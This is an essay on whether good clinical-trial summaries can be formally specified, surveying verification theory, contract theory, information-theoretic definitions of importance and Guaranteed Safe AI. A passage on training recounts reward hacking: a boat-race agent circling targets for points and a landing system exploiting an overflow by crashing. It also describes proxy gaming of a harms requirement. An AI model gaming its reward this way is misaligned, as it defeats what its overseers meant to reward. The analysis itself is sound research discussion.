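Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, explained why errors in specifications are so hard to eliminate. He began with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

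In Smith's view, a proof would not have helped, because a proof relates a program to a model of the world, and the designers' model did not include the moon. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions correspond to models, but nobody has one for how models correspond to the world. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, later made a similar point in a column that egdaylight quotes: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

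The trial record is a model in Smith's sense. A proof that a summary satisfies S would connect the summary to the record, but not to the 400 patients. If patients left the trial because the drug made them ill and the record had no field for their reasons, a summary could satisfy every condition and still mislead the doctor.

Smith also asked whose intention a system must match to be "correct". In his example, the people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and after several more steps a technician has to tell two volts from four on an incoming wire. A trial summary involves a similar but shorter chain. The patient wants to know whether to take the drug, the doctor wants a fair account of the evidence, and the programmer is asked to check that the numbers match.

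The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but argued that a running program is a physical process, so a proof can never guarantee how it will perform. This limits what any proof covers, including seL4's, but it has no bearing on whether someone can write S, because the objection would still apply even if S were perfect.

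### Why contracts stay incomplete

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, and real contracts never manage it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the goals people give to AI systems fall short for much the same reasons. Several of these reasons also apply to S:

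- People can't think of everything. The authors of S may not have foreseen a trial that stopped early or changed its primary outcome halfway through.
- Thinking and drafting cost money. At some point another rule about rare adverse events isn't worth the work.
- A contract can't usefully depend on something that a court cannot observe or verify. The reader's belief is like this.
- The parties expect to learn more, so they leave gaps to renegotiate later. The CONSORT group has already revised its list once.

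*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. A complete contract would need a reward r(x, y) for every pair of input and output, which the paper calls "practically infeasible", partly because nobody can go through all the possible outputs. But the two-line specification for sorting covers infinitely many lists without listing them, so the number of possible summaries is only a problem if no short rule separates the good ones from the bad.

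Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and shared customs fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it because she knows other people would blame her for breaking it, even though the contract never mentions vases. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes will knock the vase over.

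Adding a rule about vases would not be enough, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that somebody urgently needs, or the vase might be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They would rather build systems that can consult those norms when the instructions don't cover a situation. Medical writers already do this when no checklist covers an unusual trial.

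Their paper also gives a reason to be careful with partial specifications. Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the other parts. Economists give the example of teachers who are paid according to test scores and so spend their time on test preparation. If a company rewarded a model only for matching the numbers and writing true sentences, leaving out the harms would not lower its reward.

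This shows that contracts are routinely incomplete, and why. Most of the reasons concern cost, foresight and evidence, so they support the claims that nobody has written S and that nobody could fully confirm it. They don't show that there is no fact about what makes a summary good.

### A proof that harm cannot be specified

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) tries to prove, with a theorem, that harm cannot be completely specified. Young first rejects three ways of specifying it. A list of harmful acts fails because chemotherapy can be right for a patient with a chance of a cure and wrong for one in palliative care. Predicting which acts will turn out to be harmful requires a definition of harm to check the predictions against. A system of rules does not cover the kinds of harm that its writers left out, such as emotional harm.

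The theorem itself uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about a quantity O. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something already certain. Let Z stand for the information in a specification. (Young calls it I, which is also the symbol for mutual information.) The mutual information I(O; Z) is the part of the uncertainty about O that disappears for someone who knows Z:

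I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let O be the true verdict on whether something is harmful.
2. A complete specification would leave no uncertainty about O, so H(O | Z) would be 0 and I(O; Z) would equal H(O).
3. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that Z does not.
4. Therefore H(O | Z) is above 0, and I(O; Z) < H(O). No specification of harm is complete.

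The conclusion depends entirely on step 3. If "external" means only that O is defined somewhere outside the specification, the step is false. A coin is external to the notebook where someone records how it landed, yet the notebook contains the full 1 bit of information about the result. People also knew what a sorted list was before anyone specified it, and a two-line specification captures the idea completely. If "external" means that no specification can fully capture O, step 3 assumes what the theorem is meant to prove.

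In a later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) adds the condition that H(O) is above 0, since otherwise I(O; Z) and H(O) could both be 0. Young now also appeals to the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal can't add information about its source. But that result allows I(O; Z) to equal H(O), which is what a complete specification would achieve, so the strict inequality still has to come from externality. In the earlier paper, Young accepts that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

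There is a narrower argument in the same work that does hold up. Young defines the semantic entropy of a word as the uncertainty about what people mean by it:

−Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

where P(m) is the share of people who give the word the meaning m. Suppose half of all doctors take "important harms" to mean serious adverse events, a quarter take it to mean events that made patients stop the drug, and a quarter take it to mean anything more common on the drug. The semantic entropy is then 1.5 bits. One fixed definition can't match all three groups whenever their meanings lead to different verdicts.

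That is a real limit, but S can often avoid it by treating the doctor's meaning as part of r. The remaining disagreement is between doctors who have the same needs and use the words in the same way, and its extent has to be measured.

So the general theorem gives no reason to think that a good summary cannot be specified. If it did, it would also rule out specifying the condition on numbers, which a program can check exactly once the claims are in a fixed format. The narrower argument does apply to summaries wherever readers mean different things by "important". Young's own example is a hospital that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, which resembles weighing the invented drug's benefits against its harms. The example is also hard to reconcile with the theorem's assumption that a true verdict O exists in every case.

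### Hard to write is not impossible

Harm is a good test of this reply, because so many people have failed to define it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes a description of the notion as a "Frankensteinian jumble", but still offers a formal analysis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, includes a definition on which, roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

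That definition is precise enough for a proof once it has a causal model, a value for each outcome and a default. If a drug keeps a patient out of hospital but causes a serious adverse event, whether it harmed the patient depends on how bad each outcome is and on what counts as the default. The definition therefore replaces a vague question with two or three exact ones, but whoever supplies the values and the default still has to settle the disputed part. The paper calls the definition only "an appealing starting point".

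The history of software specification is also a reason to doubt that a complete specification is impossible. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues remarked that the specification of any reasonable operating system filled volumes and that nobody believed it was complete. Thirty years later, the seL4 team had a specification of its small operating-system kernel that it could prove the code against. Galois acknowledges in a footnote that the systems we can specify today became specifiable only through half a century of work on the tools. The comparison is limited, though, because the seL4 team could design its kernel with verification in mind, while nobody can make doctors agree on which harms are important.

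### Training needs a goal too

Anyone who gives up on specifications still has to tell a model what to do. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores outputs so that training can favour the better ones. Stoica and colleagues call this a weak form of solution specification. It is also formal in a literal sense. If r(x, y) is the score and τ is a pass mark, then

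S(x, y): r(x, y) ≥ τ

gives a definite verdict on every record and every summary. Nobody would mistake it for a definition of a good summary, but it shows that writing down some complete S is easy. The hard part is having grounds to believe that it is the right one. This reply therefore defeats the claim that no complete formal statement can be written, while leaving untouched the claim that nobody could confirm it.

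Training also makes mistakes in the goal more serious, because it searches for whatever behaviour scores well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race. A commenter on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* recalls a system that was supposed to learn to land simulated aircraft on a carrier. An overflow error gave it a good score for crashing into the deck at very high speed, a strategy that few human programmers would think to try.

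Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable. They would focus on designing incomplete goals well, as economists do with incomplete contracts. Galois takes a similar position on software. The company wants new kinds of specification with the virtues of a test case, which covers very little but is useful as soon as someone writes it.

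## The view that a good summary can be defined mathematically

Some researchers have tried to write the hard part of S directly. For about a century, statisticians have had an exact definition of a summary that loses no information. Information theorists, economists and computer scientists have since proposed definitions for summaries that have to lose some. Each definition replaces a word such as "important" with a formula, and somebody must supply an input to that formula, such as a model of the data, a list of weights or an account of what the reader wants.

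### Sufficient statistics

In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a number or set of numbers that keeps everything the data reveal about some unknown quantity. Take the 200 patients on the drug in the invented trial, and assume that each had the same unknown risk θ of going into hospital, independently of the others. Any particular list of 200 results with 30 admissions then has probability

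θ^30 × (1 − θ)^170

The formula depends on how many patients went into hospital but not on which ones, so a doctor who knows the count would learn nothing more about the risk θ from the individual results. By the same argument, the counts 30 of 200 and 40 of 200 are sufficient for comparing the drug with placebo. The risk ratio alone isn't sufficient, because 15 of 200 and 20 of 200 would also give 0.75, but with a wider interval, from 0.40 to 1.42.

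Whether the two counts are sufficient depends on the assumption about θ. If men and women had different risks, the two counts would lose information, and a sufficient summary would need four counts. Someone has to choose both the model and the unknown quantity. Here the unknown quantity is the risk of hospital admission, so the counts leave out serious adverse events.

*SelfReflect* (2025) applies the idea to prose rather than numbers. A language model answers the same question many times, and a summary describes the range of its answers. The summary is ideal if it is as useful as the answers for predicting one more answer from the same model. For a trial, the equivalent might be a summary that lets a reader predict the next patient's results as well as the full record would. An 80-word summary of a real record will rarely be that informative, so the other definitions measure how much a summary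 loses.

### Weights for units of meaning

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, treats a text as a set of weights on "semantic units", or atomic pieces of information. Each unit i has three weights: d_i in the source, s_i in the summary and k_i in what the reader already knows. Each set of weights adds up to 1. With n units in all, Peyrard defines

redundancy = log n + Σ s_i log s_i

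relevance = Σ s_i log d_i

informativeness = −Σ s_i log k_i

Redundancy is 0 when the summary gives its units equal weight, and it rises as the summary repeats units. Relevance is high when the summary concentrates on units that are prominent in the source, and informativeness is high when it concentrates on units the reader doesn't know.

To combine them, Peyrard looks for a target weight w_i, the importance of unit i. It should rise with d_i and fall with k_i, the target weights should add up to 1, and the information from the source and from the reader's knowledge should combine by addition. Only one kind of formula meets these requirements:

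w_i = (1/C) × d_i^α / k_i^β

C makes the weights add up to 1, while α and β set how much the source and the reader's knowledge count. The best summary is the one with the smallest divergence from the target:

divergence = Σ s_i log(s_i / w_i)

The divergence is 0 when the summary matches the target exactly. Minimising it amounts to maximising α × relevance + β × informativeness − redundancy.

Suppose the invented trial has three units: the primary result, the harms and the secondary result. If the reader knows all three equally well and α = 1, the target weights equal the source weights. The table compares a balanced summary with an exaggerated version of B, which omits the harms and emphasises symptoms. The figures use natural logarithms. Peyrard uses bits, which would multiply every figure by about 1.44.

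| Source weights (primary, harms, secondary) | Divergence of a summary weighted 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Divergence of a summary weighted 0.2, 0, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The 0.93, for example, is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2). The ranking reverses when the source weights change, although the summaries stay the same. But the ranking is fairly stable, because if the source weights move steadily from the first row to the second, it reverses only when the secondary result has about 54% of the weight, and few doctors would give it that much.

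One of Peyrard's interpretations of d_i is how often the unit occurs in the source. Under this interpretation, a formula might put most of the weight on symptoms, because a trial record could easily have one line on hospital admissions and forty on symptom scores, one for each questionnaire and visit.

The reader's knowledge also matters. Suppose the doctor has already read a safety warning about the drug, so her weights k_i are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 1 and the source weights in the first row, the importance of the harms falls from 0.3 to 0.125. This is reasonable if she remembers the warning but risky if she has forgotten it.

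The divergence can also penalise leaving out a unit less than weighting the units badly. Under the first row's weights, a summary that drops the harms and keeps the other two units in proportion has a divergence of 0.36. One that reports all three but weights them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 has a divergence of 0.58, so the theory ranks the summary without the harms higher. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an older kind of formula without this fault. A summary's score is the total weight of the concepts it covers, with each counted at most once, and the best summary is the set of sentences with the highest score that fits the word limit. Omitting the harms then lowers the score by exactly 0.3. Fast algorithms can find a selection whose score is within a guaranteed fraction of the best, but someone still has to list the concepts and weight them.

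Peyrard tested the theory on two collections of machine-written summaries that people had already graded, using words as the units. For ordinary summaries, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.294 with the human grades, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the graders did, compared with about 61% for the best rival formula. Peyrard accepts that words are not really semantic units. For example, if A had swapped the two trial groups and reported 30 admissions on placebo and 40 on the drug, it would contain the same words and get the same score.

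Language models already give some kinds of information more weight than others when they summarise. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which questions about randomised trials one could answer from model-written summaries of different lengths. Summaries of 10 words usually conveyed what the study was about, but statistical significance appeared mainly in those of 100 words or more. The weights are therefore measurable, but that doesn't show that they are right for a doctor who wants an 80-word summary.

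### Length against distortion

Engineers who compress sound and images use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded. It gives the smallest number of bits that can represent a signal if the average distortion must stay below some limit. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt it to text. Let T be a source text drawn at random, Y its summary, ℓ(T) the length of T and L the average length. A function d(y, t) gives the distortion when y summarises t. Then

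R(D) = the minimum of I(Y; T | ℓ(T)) / L over all summarisers whose average distortion is at most D

where I is mutual information, as in Young's theorem, here among texts of the same length. Arda and Yener prove that if every summary is a fixed fraction of its source's length, that fraction cannot be below R(D) without the average distortion exceeding D. In their toy example there are four possible texts, each four characters long. The lowest possible average distortion is 0.75 with one-character summaries, 0.25 with up to two characters and 0 with up to three.

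A result like this could help with trial summaries by proving that a word limit is too tight. But it requires a distortion measure, d. In the toy example, Arda and Yener wrote out a table of distortions by hand. For news articles, they used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. They say that how best to choose the measure is an open research topic.

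Counting unanswered questions makes the distortion easier to interpret. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) defines distortion as the percentage of questions about the source that a summary fails to answer. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, have a language model generate the questions and arrange them in levels, from the main points down to details. If a level has N questions and the summary answers k of them, the distortion at that level is N − k. The ideal summary answers k questions in the fewest words, so it consists of the k shortest statements.

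That rule goes wrong if all the questions have equal weight. For example, sentences from A answer three questions about the invented trial. The figures for hospital admissions take 31 words, and the sentences on harms and symptoms take about 13 each. The ideal summary that answers two questions would report the harms and symptoms and leave out hospital admissions, the primary outcome. Putting hospital admissions on a higher level would fix this, but Gong and colleagues note that the weight of each level depends on the task and leave it implicit.

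### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, did away with the distortion function. Instead, someone chooses a variable V that the summary should be informative about. A good summariser minimises

I(Y; T) − β × I(Y; V)

The first term penalises all the information the summary retains from the source. The second rewards what the summary reveals about V, and β sets their relative weight. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), the method arose because most distributions lack an exact minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary that loses no information about V.

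*BottleSum* (West, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) used the method to shorten sentences from news articles, with the next sentence in the article as V. In its example, one sentence includes Hong Kong's population of over 7 million and the next is about the city's return to Chinese control in 1997, so the population can be cut. *InftyThink+* (2026) defines the best summary of a model's unfinished reasoning in the same way, except that V is the correctness of the final answer.

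Choosing V means deciding what is important. For the invented trial, V could be the drug's true effect on hospital admissions. The best summary would then probably omit the serious adverse events, because mentioning them increases the penalty and reveals little about V.

Another weakness of mutual information is that it doesn't penalise consistent errors that can be reversed. If a summariser always swapped "placebo" and "the drug", anyone who knew this could swap them back, so its summaries would carry as much information about V as correct ones. They would still mislead doctors who didn't know about the swap. *COSMIC* (2024), which grades summarisers by mutual information, acknowledges that this measures how useful a summary could be in the best case.

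*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with summaries that serve as an AI agent's memory. If the only goal is to predict V, a model can do well by inventing plausible text that correlates with V. The paper therefore adds a second goal, high mutual information between the new summary and the material it was written from. A consistent swap of drug and placebo would satisfy that formula too. In practice, however, a language model estimates both quantities by reading the summaries, and it would probably notice the swap because it understands ordinary English.

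### Making the same decision

In the late 1990s Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval, discussed how to evaluate summaries of book reviews for librarians. In *Automatic summarising* she considered a test based on their work: a summary is good if librarians make the same decisions about buying books from the summaries as from the full reviews. For a reader r, a record t and a summary y, the condition is

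Decide(r, y) = Decide(r, t)

This is attractive for S because it covers both importance and the reader's impression, but it depends heavily on what the reader values. Suppose a doctor takes the trial's figures at face value, ignores symptoms and considers one serious adverse event c times as bad as one hospital admission. Given the full record (5 fewer admissions and 6 more serious adverse events per 100 patients), she would prescribe the drug if 5 > 6c, or c is below about 0.83. After reading B, which mentions no harms, she would prescribe it whatever c is. So B fails for doctors with c above 0.83 but passes for everyone else, because they would have prescribed the drug anyway.

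The condition also accepts outputs that hardly anyone would call summaries. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) states the general principle that two cases can share a summary if and only if they have the same best action. If the only decision is whether to prescribe, the word "prescribe" is then a perfect summary. A doctor wants more because she has other decisions to make, such as what to tell the patient and which side effects to watch for.

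*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives an exact definition of a good summary for a family of questions. Two possible records belong to the same group if they give the same answer to every question. If there are N groups, an exact summary needs at least log₂ N bits. Adding questions can increase N but never reduce it. The paper requires deciding which answers to preserve before choosing how to compress the records.

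Theorems connect the decision-based definition to mutual information. *COSMIC* proves upper and lower bounds on how often a decision based on the summary will be wrong, whatever the decision is, and both improve as I(Y; T) rises. Its reason for wanting a result about every decision is that the relevant ones are hard to list. Jeong and colleagues bound the cost of relying on a summary. For a single decision with a payoff between −M and M, their bound reduces to

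average loss ≤ √2 × M × √I(V; T | Y)

where I(V; T | Y) is the information about V that the record contains and the summary has lost. If M = 1 and the summary loses 0.02 units of information, measured with natural logarithms, the average loss is at most 0.2. The bound assumes that the reader makes the best possible use of the summary.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Bins*, tries to compare summaries without choosing a particular decision. Suppose each summary must be one of k possible messages. Whitmeyer calls a scheme for assigning messages to cases maximal if no other scheme with at most k messages is at least as good for every decision and better for some. Under a mild condition on the data, the maximal schemes are those that use all k messages and sort cases hierarchically, first into broad categories and then into finer ones. One maximal scheme for trials might first separate effective drugs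 from ineffective ones, while another might first separate safe drugs from unsafe ones. Choosing between them still requires specifying a decision, or at least having some idea of which decisions matter most.

One can also test the condition directly. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, trained a model to predict a restaurant's later rating from its first ten reviews, then selected sentences that led the model to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Of the four kinds of summary they showed readers, only theirs helped them do significantly better than chance at guessing which of two restaurants would end up rated higher. But training the model required thousands of restaurants whose later ratings were known, and there is no comparable set of correct answers for a doctor's decision to prescribe.

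In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model compressed company filings and transcripts of earnings calls to less than 5% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each text was good, neutral or bad news for investors. Compression changed the judgement for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls, whereas rereading the original changed it for 7.0% and 5.7%. Asking the first model to keep caveats and comparisons reduced the changes from compression to 21.2% and 22.1%. The readers were models and the texts were financial, so the rates may not apply to doctors, but the experiment shows that the condition is precise enough to measure.

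### Formal semantics

Formal semantics, a field between linguistics and logic, can be used to define the Entailed condition. In 1970 the logician Richard Montague proposed treating English as a formal language. In his approach, the meaning of a sentence is the set of situations in which it is true, and one can work out that set from the meanings of the words and how they combine. This gives t ⊨ s an exact meaning for English sentences as well as formal ones.

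Let D be the set of patients on the drug and H the set of patients who went into hospital. "Most patients on the drug stayed out of hospital" then means

|D − H| > |D ∩ H|

or that more of the drug patients are outside H than in it. The record gives 170 and 30, so the sentence follows. Replacing "most" with "nearly all" makes the translation harder, because someone has to decide whether 85% is enough. The answer may depend on the disease and on what the reader expected.

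Linguists have written exact rules of this kind for parts of English, but not for everything a medical writer might say. Programs that judge entailment directly from the English avoid the translation, but they make mistakes. Even a complete set of rules would accept B, because its suggestion that the drug keeps people out of hospital belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Entailment also does not show that the number of serious adverse events matters more than the colour of the pill, if both are in the record.

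### Choosing the inputs

A definition can be sound even if it needs an input. Sorting patient files has a specification, for example, even though someone must first choose whether to sort by age or surname. A journal could set weights for its readers once and apply them to every trial. The CONSORT group did something close to this when it voted on what an abstract should contain, in effect giving a weight of 1 to each item it kept and 0 to the rest. Writing the inputs down can also make disagreements clearer. Two doctors who disagree about B might find that one is using c = 0.5 and the other c = 2.

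However, a journal's weights would be useful only if someone could apply them to an ordinary English summary. They would have to divide the text into units and recognise the same unit in different words, and none of these formulas includes a method for doing either. Peyrard leaves the choice of units open and suggests finding α, β and the reader's knowledge by fitting them to human judgements of summaries, which would make the formula only as reliable as those judgements. A mathematical definition looks achievable for one kind of reader with one decision to make, but one that works for any doctor's purposes would need inputs that nobody has yet supplied.

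## The view that proving limited properties is enough

A programmer can prove that prescribing software never recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, even though nobody has a formal definition of good medical care. Defenders of partial specifications want to treat language models the same way, proving whatever someone can state exactly and using other methods for the rest.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) shows that proof can find faults that testing misses. Of the 832 small sets of clinical rules it used, 612 broke a stated safety property. A solver, a program that works out whether any input can make a logical formula true, found all 612 violations in about 3 milliseconds per rule set. Tests with 1,000 random inputs per rule set missed 43. In 27 of those cases, the fault appeared only after a particular sequence of visits, for example when the software dropped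 a patient's stated treatment preference. A leading language model also found all 612 and judged the other 220 safe, but it gave no proof that they were.

The researchers also translated a published guideline on feverish infants into rules. The solver proved that the rules never sent home a baby who should stay in hospital under the guideline, for any of the 1,696 combinations of age and test results. When the researchers left one blood count out of the rules, the solver found a counterexample in which a 22-day-old was discharged with an abnormal result. These proofs depend on a physician stating the safety properties correctly, and they don't cover free text.

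### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, turns this approach into a general plan for AI safety. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can act only through outputs that the verifier has approved.

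The world model is necessary whenever the specification concerns consequences. S(x, y) relates a trial record to a summary, so one can check it without knowing what happens after the summary is written. Checking that "no patient comes to harm because of the summary" requires a model of events in the clinic.

The model will sometimes be wrong, and the paper shows how to allow for that in a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

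(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The examples in the last column apply their scale to trial summaries:

| Level | Safety specification | For trial summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | release whatever the model writes |
| 1 | a pool of human judges | doctors grade the summaries |
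| 2 | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | a language model applies the CONSORT items |
| 3 | hand-written formal specifications of limited properties | the harms in the summary match the record |
| 4 | logic at the top level, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | the Covers condition, with a trained network as Important |
| 5 | parts that AI writes and people audit | AI-written definitions of each important harm, all audited |
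| 6 | hand-written specifications of comprehensive properties | a formal definition of "does not mislead the reader" |
| 7 | everything that people might want, in all contexts | the ideal summary for every reader, and everything else besides |

A separate scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). The paper calls for at least level 8, where one knows how much of the space of possible cases the verifier has covered. The certainty of a check is therefore separate from the breadth of the property it checks. A proof that the harms match the record gives near certainty about a narrow property, whereas a language model applying CONSORT gives weak evidence about a much broader one.

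Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard the upper levels are. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts. "Consider the new drug" might keep one patient out of hospital and give another a serious adverse event, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead forbid advice that the AI system believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

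A measurable proxy for harm might work until someone optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a model trained to satisfy "mention the serious adverse events" could learn to mention them in the last few words of every summary. Learning the specification from data is also difficult, because with most kinds of data, several reward functions fit equally well, even if the data are unlimited.

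The paper also lists easier targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Replacing "dangerous DNA" with a list of pathogens makes the property provable, but the proof doesn't cover any pathogen missing from the list. Similarly, requiring a harms field in every summary gives a property that can be proved, but that property doesn't cover anything outside the field.

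### Specifying the whole system

A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than one of its parts, an idea that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes from the work of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry on verified AI. For example, a car might brake automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so the neural network that interprets the images has no complete specification. But the car as a whole has a simple one, which is to stay at least a certain distance from every object. Engineers can then work backwards from this specification to find which of the network's errors matter. Failing to detect a lorry could cause a collision, but mistaking it for a bus is harmless if the car brakes for both.

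This works for the car because a collision is easier to define than a pedestrian. It probably doesn't work for a summariser, because the larger system includes the doctor and her patients, and a good prescribing decision is at least as hard to define as a good summary.

System-level design can still help with a more modest problem. If a system releases only summaries that pass a check, it may never release one for a difficult record. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an architecture for machines in which an advanced controller operates only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. A summariser could similarly let the language model write up to five drafts and, if none passes the check, print a plain summary from a template. Every admissible record would then get a summary that meets the partial specification.

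### Templates and references

For the invented trial, a partly provable summariser might produce this:

> Primary outcome: 30 of 200 patients on the drug and 40 of 200 on placebo went into hospital (risk ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.49 to 1.15).
>
> Serious adverse events: 24 of 200 on the drug and 12 of 200 on placebo.
>
> Comment: (written by the language model)

A template is the simplest way to produce the first two lines. A programmer writes each sentence with gaps and names the record field that fills each one, and a program copies in the values. The proof is short, because the numbers are right for every record that satisfies the precondition P if the copying and arithmetic are correct. P must require that the fields exist and that at least one placebo patient was hospitalised, since otherwise calculating the risk ratio would mean dividing by zero.

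Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* that carefully built templates can guarantee that a text contains no invented facts, but that they take a lot of work, suit only one domain and may sound robotic.

A template could write the whole of summary A. Even the sentence saying that the trial "does not settle whether the drug prevents hospitalisation" could come from a rule that prints it whenever the interval includes 1. So a proof could cover all 67 words of a good summary without any language model. But the programmer would have decided in advance what matters in a trial of this kind. If a trial stopped early, the template would produce the same four sentences and not mention the early stop.

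Torroba Hennigen and colleagues want to keep the guarantee on values while letting a model choose the words. Their method, SymGen, has three steps:

1. The model receives the record as a list of named fields.
2. It writes a draft that refers to fields instead of giving their values, for example DRUG_HOSPITALISED instead of 30.
3. A program replaces each reference with the value from the record.

They tested it on summaries of basketball games. In a sample of 20 games, the two language models they used (now several years old) chose the right field more than 99.5% of the time. References added afterwards by searching the data for matching values were right less than half the time, because the same number often occurs in several fields. In a study with 60 people, readers who could see the references took 20% less time to decide whether a summary contained an error, but they were no better at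 finding one.

The resulting theorem is that every inserted value equals the value of the field the model named. It doesn't cover numbers that the model types itself or the words around an inserted value. For example, if the model writes "DRUG_SERIOUS_EVENTS patients on the drug went into hospital", the program correctly inserts 24, but the sentence is false.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding controls the form of the text while the model is writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token v a probability p(v). Someone first writes a grammar that defines the permissible texts. A program then repeats these steps:

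1. It reads the text so far and works out which tokens could come next in some complete text that obeys the grammar.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. For a permissible token, the new probability is q(v) = p(v) / (total probability of the permissible tokens).
4. It draws the next token from q. The end marker is permissible only when the text is complete.

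Suppose the trial record lists 24 serious adverse events on the drug. The text so far is "Serious adverse events on the drug:" and the model gives probability 0.5 to "30", 0.3 to "24" and 0.2 to "none". If the grammar requires a number, the probabilities become 0.625 for "30" and 0.375 for "24", so the harms field can't be left empty but will probably be wrong. If the program instead builds the grammar from the record, the only token allowed is "24", and its probability becomes 1.

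*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every text which reaches the end marker obeys the grammar. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a stronger result. Under its assumptions, the checker allows a partial text exactly when it can be completed into a valid one, so the model never gets stuck and no valid text is blocked. *ChopChop* (2025) extends the method from grammars to any rule for which a program can tell whether a partial text can still be completed to satisfy it.

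None of these theorems is about whether the text is true. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that the guarantee doesn't show that the model will finish, although a length limit in the grammar would solve that. The paper measures how much freedom a grammar leaves by adding up log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step. Fixed text scores 0 bits, and an unrestricted 50-token comment from a vocabulary of 50,000 scores about 780.

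Constrained decoding can also distort what the model would have written. For example, a grammar might require the sentence on harms to include the count. Without the grammar, the model might start this sentence with "Serious" 40% of the time and always continue acceptably. The other 60% of the time it might start with "No", usually on the way to "No serious harms occurred", and only 1% of these sentences would be acceptable ("No fewer than 24 patients..."). If the system drew whole sentences and discarded the unacceptable ones, about 1.5% of those it kept would start with "No". With constrained decoding, 60% would, because the grammar allows "No" as long as some acceptable sentence starts with it. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that such differences can occur.

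*ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well models extract data from documents, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding for structured output. It found that accuracy can fall when a provider enforces the structure, possibly because a model working from instructions alone can skip a difficult field, while the enforced structure requires an entry. If the harms field accepts only numbers and a record has no data on serious adverse events, the model has to invent a number. It would be better for the program to fill the field itself, or to print "not reported" when the record has no figure.

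Even the names of fields can affect the content. The model reads each name before it writes the value, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats the names as instructions. A field called "main benefit" might get a more favourable entry than one called "primary outcome", and both entries would fit the grammar. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) therefore scores structure and content separately. It found 13 errors in content, not counting harmless differences in punctuation and spacing.

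### Checking numbers before display

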